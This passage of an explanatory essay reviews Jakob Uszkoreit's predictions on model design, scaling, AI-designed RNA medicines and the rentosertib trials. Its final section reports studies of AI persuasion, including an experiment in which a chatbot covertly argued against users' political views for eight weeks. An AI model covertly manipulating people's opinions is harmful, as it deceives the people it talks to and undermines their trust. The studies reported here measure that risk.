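Whether "the same recipe" is enough therefore depends on what the recipe includes. If it means only predicting the next word with ever larger models, InstructGPT and R1 are both evidence that it isn't enough. If it also includes human feedback, reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, neither experiment settles the question. Uszkoreit's remark doesn't settle it either, because he was explaining what it had taken to make language models work "to the extent that it works today" rather than predicting where they would stop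 improving.

### Simpler designs and the chips that run them

Uszkoreit predicted that model architectures would "actually get simpler from here, and be driven by hardware", according to the description of *AI-Powered Biological Software with Jakob Uszkoreit, CEO of Inceptive*, an August 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors.

Uszkoreit's account of the Transformer on What's Your Problem? suggests why. The designers had to simplify what the network did at each word so that it could process all the words in parallel on GPUs. His co-author Llion Jones recalled on the Nvidia panel that the team had started "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it improved.

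The Vision Transformer followed the same pattern by removing most of the parts designed specifically for images. An experiment in the paper's appendix shows how a design that seems efficient by other measures can be impractical on real hardware. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a network that applies attention along the rows of a picture and then along its columns. Its accuracy seemed reasonable for the number of operations, but their implementation ran too slowly on Google's chips for large experiments.

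More recent designs support only half of the prediction. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that DeepSeek designed its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's chips run them poorly as a result. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can inspect the design. Most layers are partly split into many small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. Processing a token therefore takes much less computation than in a dense model of the same total size.

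Such a network is designed closely around the hardware, but it is hardly simpler than the Transformer of 2017. It needs an extra component to choose the experts, and its designers must prevent a few experts from handling most of the input. But each expert is still a plain network, and the model still uses self-attention, so the prediction is hard to judge without a definition of "simpler". Model design also influences the choice of hardware. Patel says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different designs lead the two companies toward different hardware.

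### Kaiser, Sutskever and the next design

On the Nvidia panel, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made the clearest call for a successor. He said that the world needed "something better than the transformer" and that he thought everyone on stage hoped for one. Uszkoreit was on stage, but Gomez's remark does not establish that Uszkoreit shared this hope.

Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote both the Transformer and the Universal Transformer papers with Uszkoreit, has gone further in interviews. While at OpenAI, he called reasoning a new paradigm that was "only starting" and said reasoning models learn from about a tenth as much data, according to TeamDay's *Reasoning Models Are Just Getting Started*. In a later conversation, Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, he said coding agents had made his research ten times as productive, but he was unsure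 whether Transformers can generalize the way people do.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more skeptical about scale. In the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He has an interest in the answer, since his company is betting on new research.

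*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, counters this skepticism by arguing that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. Progress since Sutskever's interview has been fast. Kelly and colleagues mention computer-checked advances on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the hardest subjects in mathematics. But developers have changed their training methods as well as adding computation, so this progress doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough.

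Humanity's First Exam gives some support to the complaint about generalization. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the stock solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question writers had changed. But the comparison with people needs care, because the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while the people who tried one question from each group, without tools, got 90.8% right. A better test of Sutskever's claim would measure how many examples a person and a model each need to learn an unfamiliar task.

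## AI-designed medicines and other expectations

Uszkoreit expects AI's next large effects to be in biology, where training examples are much scarcer than in language. Three events in late 2020 led him to found Inceptive: the birth of his daughter, the first efficacy results for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, and the success of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind neural network that predicts protein shapes.

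### Why biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 easily beat every other method at CASP14, a contest for such predictions. On What's Your Problem?, Uszkoreit called this a great example of what AI can do, because people had failed at the problem even though they understand its physics.

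Uszkoreit gave Pande and colleagues two reasons why the physics doesn't help much in practice. A cell contains a great many interacting molecules, and biologists are far from knowing them all. Even if they did, computers are too slow to solve the basic equations for systems large enough to matter in biology. A neural network gets around both problems by learning from examples. Uszkoreit sees a parallel in language, where nobody ever produced a theory complete enough to turn into a program that understands it.

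In 2024 Uszkoreit told McLennan that nobody understands how even a single cell works, and that he thinks no individual ever will. This makes biology harder for AI. Developers of language models can draw on human examples and judgments, because people can read a translation and tell whether it is good. Nobody can tell from reading an RNA sequence what it will do in a patient, so he expects biology to need more tweaks on top of pre-training than language did.

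AlphaFold 2 supports only part of his argument. It shows that a network with enough examples can learn something that theory couldn't calculate, but not that a network can predict how a cell will respond to a drug. Uszkoreit himself told McLennan that solving protein structure would not by itself solve drug design. He was less careful in June 2026, when he said in a press release that "life follows rules of such complexity that only AI can learn them." The rules may well be too complex for people to learn, but that doesn't mean a network can learn them, especially without the data.

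### The RNA data shortage and Inceptive's method

RNA, like a protein, is a chain of building blocks, but it has four kinds, called bases, instead of about twenty. One type of RNA, messenger RNA (mRNA), carries the instructions a cell uses to make a protein. Uszkoreit recalls that in 2020 there were about 200,000 known protein structures and perhaps 1,200 known RNA structures. He gave similar figures in VentureBeat's *This ex-Googler helped launch the gen AI boom* (2023), citing a few hundred thousand for proteins and under 2,000 for RNA.

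More RNA structures would only partly solve the problem. RNA holds its shape less firmly than protein, so Uszkoreit wanted to predict a molecule's function directly. That requires measurements of function, such as how much protein a cell makes from a given mRNA.

A short calculation shows why a laboratory can't just test everything. An mRNA spells out each amino acid with a group of three bases. There are 61 such groups for 20 amino acids, so about three spellings for each. The number of mRNA sequences that encode the same protein of 100 amino acids is therefore around

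$$3^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{47}.$$

All of the sequences specify the same protein, but a cell may produce much more of it from one than from another. A laboratory can measure only a tiny sample of the sequences, and a model has to predict the rest.

Natural RNA doesn't supply the missing data either, because evolution has little reason to explore every possible molecule. A designer who wants something exceptional will almost always need new data. This is a better argument for running a laboratory than the small number of known structures, because it would still hold if the public databases grew a lot.

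Inceptive's method, as Uszkoreit described it in July 2025, is a loop:

1. Pre-train a model on all publicly available biological data.
2. Choose new molecules to make. The model proposes some of them, and the researchers pick others by rules of thumb or with less guidance.
3. Make the molecules and measure how well they perform different functions.
4. Train the model further on the results, then choose the next batch.

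The molecules that don't come from the model probably matter. If every molecule came from the model, the new data would cluster around those it already predicted to be promising, and might never reveal where its predictions are wrong. The measurements are also noisy because different people run the experiments on different days, and the model can learn those differences as if they were biological.

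RNA suits this loop because laboratories can make it fairly easily and in quantity. At the time of the interview, Inceptive had about 40 employees and worked mostly on mRNA for vaccines, cell therapies and rare diseases in which patients lack an enzyme. Uszkoreit said that, for some functions, the company's models already designed molecules that were unlike any in nature and consistently did well against strong competing designs. He gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is. He also said that nobody really understands why most of the molecules the company can design work. A drug can still be made without that understanding, but it is harder to foresee where a design will fail.

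Another way to cope with scarce data is to build known physics into the model, and Uszkoreit made a specific proposal for this to Pande and colleagues. Researchers usually train a model to predict the final shape of a protein and treat its later movements as a separate problem. He considers that division fairly arbitrary, since folding is also a movement and follows the same laws. A model with time built in could learn one rule for how a molecule changes over a short interval and apply it repeatedly. Each measurement of a moving molecule would then help it predict other movements, including folding.

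Uszkoreit cited no experiment for this, and he wondered whether existing structure models already learn something about movement on their own, which would make the gain smaller. One later result fits his general complaint about training separate models for related problems. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the protein design program RFdiffusion3 combined abilities that had required several specialized models, worked at the level of single atoms and ran about ten times faster than its predecessor. This favors merging tasks, but it doesn't test whether building time into a model helps.

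### The forecasts

Uszkoreit has made four forecasts about medicine with a date attached.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of AI on drug development start to reach an inflection point | January 2023 | January 2026 | Too vague to score |
| A revolution at least as large as that of the previous ten years | January 2023 | January 2033 | Open, and also vague |
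| A first success for a molecule designed entirely by AI | July 2025 | July 2030 | Open, with one drug in Phase 3 |
| Inceptive's molecules in clinical trials | July 2025 | About July 2030 | Open, with preclinical work under way |

Uszkoreit didn't name the trend that changes pace at his inflection point. His claim has some support if he meant investment. Fierce Biotech's *Alnylam pens $2B deal with Inceptive to transform siRNA design* mentions that in May 2026 alone, the AI drug company Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion and Bristol Myers Squibb signed a partnership with Anthropic. But if he meant drugs that reach patients, he was too early. The developers of the drug rentosertib wrote in *AI Meets IPF* in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Judging him by drugs that reach patients seems fairer, because he had predicted "real world effects".

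He sounded less confident in 2024, when he told McLennan that the understanding of life had not reached its tipping point and that drugmakers had become conservative and slow once the excitement about mRNA vaccines faded. In NTI's report, experts described recent progress in protein and genomic models as refinement rather than a fundamental shift.

The ten-year forecast is even harder to score. Uszkoreit made it conditional on the inflection point being real, and whether one revolution "seems" as large as another can't be measured. He did say it would affect everyone's lives more profoundly, so a fair test in 2033 might be whether AI-designed drugs are routinely used to treat common diseases.

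### Rentosertib and the meaning of success

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, is a good test case for the third forecast. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how an AI system identified the enzyme TNIK as a target and generative AI then produced a molecule to block it. The team went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review.

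In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues report a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, which followed safety tests in healthy volunteers. They randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 18 patients on each dose. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which treatment. One outcome was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

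AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the main results. Patients on 60 mg a day gained 98.4 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. The placebo group lost 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. The review calls the gain larger than the roughly 80 ml that patients would notice. But the comparison that matters is between the two groups, and combining the widths of the two intervals gives a rough estimate of

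$$118.7 \pm \sqrt{87.5^2+95.9^2}\approx 119\pm 130\ \text{ml}.$$

That range runs from a loss of about 11 ml to a gain of about 249 ml, so it barely includes the possibility of no benefit. The 60 mg group was also one of three dose groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by chance. Quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing. The trial justified running a bigger one, but it didn't establish that the drug works.

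Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in the bigger trial on September 9, 2026. It plans to enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, again comparing the drug with a placebo. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would put it between September 2029 and September 2030. Uszkoreit's deadline of July 2030 falls within that period.

Whether his prediction comes true will therefore depend on what "success" means. If promising Phase 2 results were enough, rentosertib had already succeeded when he spoke in July 2025, because Xu and colleagues had published such results the month before. If he meant a clear benefit in Phase 3, the results should come before his deadline. If he meant approval, it could come a few months before or after the deadline. Phase 3 is the most sensible standard, since it tests whether the drug helps patients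 and doesn't depend on how fast a regulator works.

"Entirely designed by AI" is also unclear. Uszkoreit said in July 2025 that trials of such molecules were perhaps only just starting, though rentosertib had been in trials for years. He may have overlooked it or may think its chemists did too much of the selecting and adjusting. If rentosertib succeeds, he should probably get credit, because AI chose the target and generated the molecule.

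### Inceptive and Alnylam

For his own company, Inceptive, Uszkoreit forecast only that its molecules would enter clinical trials. Its long-term aim is what he calls biological software, in which a researcher describes what a medicine should do and a model turns the description into a molecule. Such a medicine might lie dormant in the body until a disease begins and then act only where it is needed. He sees viruses as a sign that this is possible, because by one estimate five COVID particles may be enough to infect someone, and they do complicated things inside cells. He expects the first molecules to be much simpler and to do familiar jobs better, with fewer side effects.

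The most concrete step so far is Inceptive's deal with Alnylam Pharmaceuticals, a drugmaker with six approved medicines. Alnylam specializes in small interfering RNA (siRNA), short molecules that make a cell destroy a matching mRNA and so produce less of a harmful protein. It announced the deal in June 2026 and valued it at up to $2 billion. Only $30 million is upfront, partly as a purchase of Inceptive shares, and the rest depends on milestones. The collaboration runs for three years, according to Ropes & Gray's *Alnylam and Inceptive Nucleics Form AI Collaboration to Accelerate RNAi Drug Discovery* (2026).

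Inceptive's models will help choose candidates for preclinical tests, and Alnylam will develop the best ones further, so Inceptive doesn't control when a molecule reaches patients. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Inceptive planned to license its designs to drugmakers, who would run the trials. Nothing about the deal makes it unlikely that a candidate will enter trials before mid-2030. But the deal is much weaker evidence than a molecule in a trial would be, because it shows only that a leading drugmaker thinks the models are worth trying.

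Alnylam brings more than 20 years of its own siRNA data, the kind of material that Uszkoreit says is missing. But the companies say that Inceptive's model did exceptionally well within weeks on relatively small datasets, and that it can adapt to different kinds of medicine without retraining. If so, broad pre-training can replace a good deal of specialized data. The companies published no scores, dataset sizes or comparisons, and both have an interest in making the technology look good. NTI reported around the same time that biological models still struggled to generalize in new evaluations.

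### General-purpose models and the data shortage

OpenAI has challenged the data argument in a different way. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, showed that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to each of five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

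A success rate of 11% is more useful than it sounds. If each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds:

$$1-0.89^{20}\approx 0.90.$$

Some targets are harder than others, so the chance will vary. Binding is only an early step toward a medicine, which must be safe, reach the right tissue and change the course of a disease. These designs therefore don't count as the "first success" that Uszkoreit predicted.

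A model trained mainly for other purposes did work that had usually required specialized biology models, which slightly weakens Uszkoreit's argument for a specialized data effort. But specialized models trained on protein data still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Proteins are also the part of biology with the most data. A stronger challenge would be a general-purpose model that designs mRNA as well as Inceptive's models do, without access to laboratory measurements of RNA function. Even then, someone would have to make and test the molecules, and the results would be valuable for training the next model.

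### Existential risk and manipulation

When asked in July 2025 which uses of the Transformer worried him, Uszkoreit said that people exaggerate the existential risk, that AI could destroy humanity, and so pay too little attention to more immediate dangers. He was most concerned about the use of large models to manipulate people in large numbers, which he said was already happening everywhere. He also said it would be "silly" to put the existential risk at zero.

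In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

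This is good evidence against Uszkoreit's claim as it applies to public opinion, but weaker evidence about governments, newspapers and research funders. A person can easily worry about two problems at once, but a legislative committee that spends a month on one can't spend the same month on another. A study of how such institutions divide their time and money would be a better test of whether the claim applies to them.

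The evidence on manipulation is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Uszkoreit was therefore right to take this ability seriously.

But manipulation usually means influence that people don't notice, which seems to be much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.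 This is probably in part because the subject rarely comes up in ordinary use, so the chatbot had few chances to argue covertly. The study tested one policy and one way of hiding the persuasion, so it provides little evidence about fake accounts or forged videos. Neither study measured how common manipulation is, so Uszkoreit's "everywhere" remains his impression.

His remedy is to certify human-made content cryptographically, because he thinks labeling machine-made content won't work. He didn't go into details, but the standard tool is a digital signature. An author uses a secret key to compute a short code from a text or picture, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes even one letter, the check fails. Honest authors have a reason to sign their work, which gives signatures an advantage over labels on AI output that a propagandist would want to remove.

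A signature proves only that the holder of a key signed the file. People could sign text that a chatbot wrote for them, so the scheme would also need a way to verify how a file was made, such as a camera that signs each photo as it takes it. Certification could help against fake journalists and forged recordings, but it would do little about the strongest effect Velez and colleagues found, because the people who changed their minds already knew they were talking to a machine.
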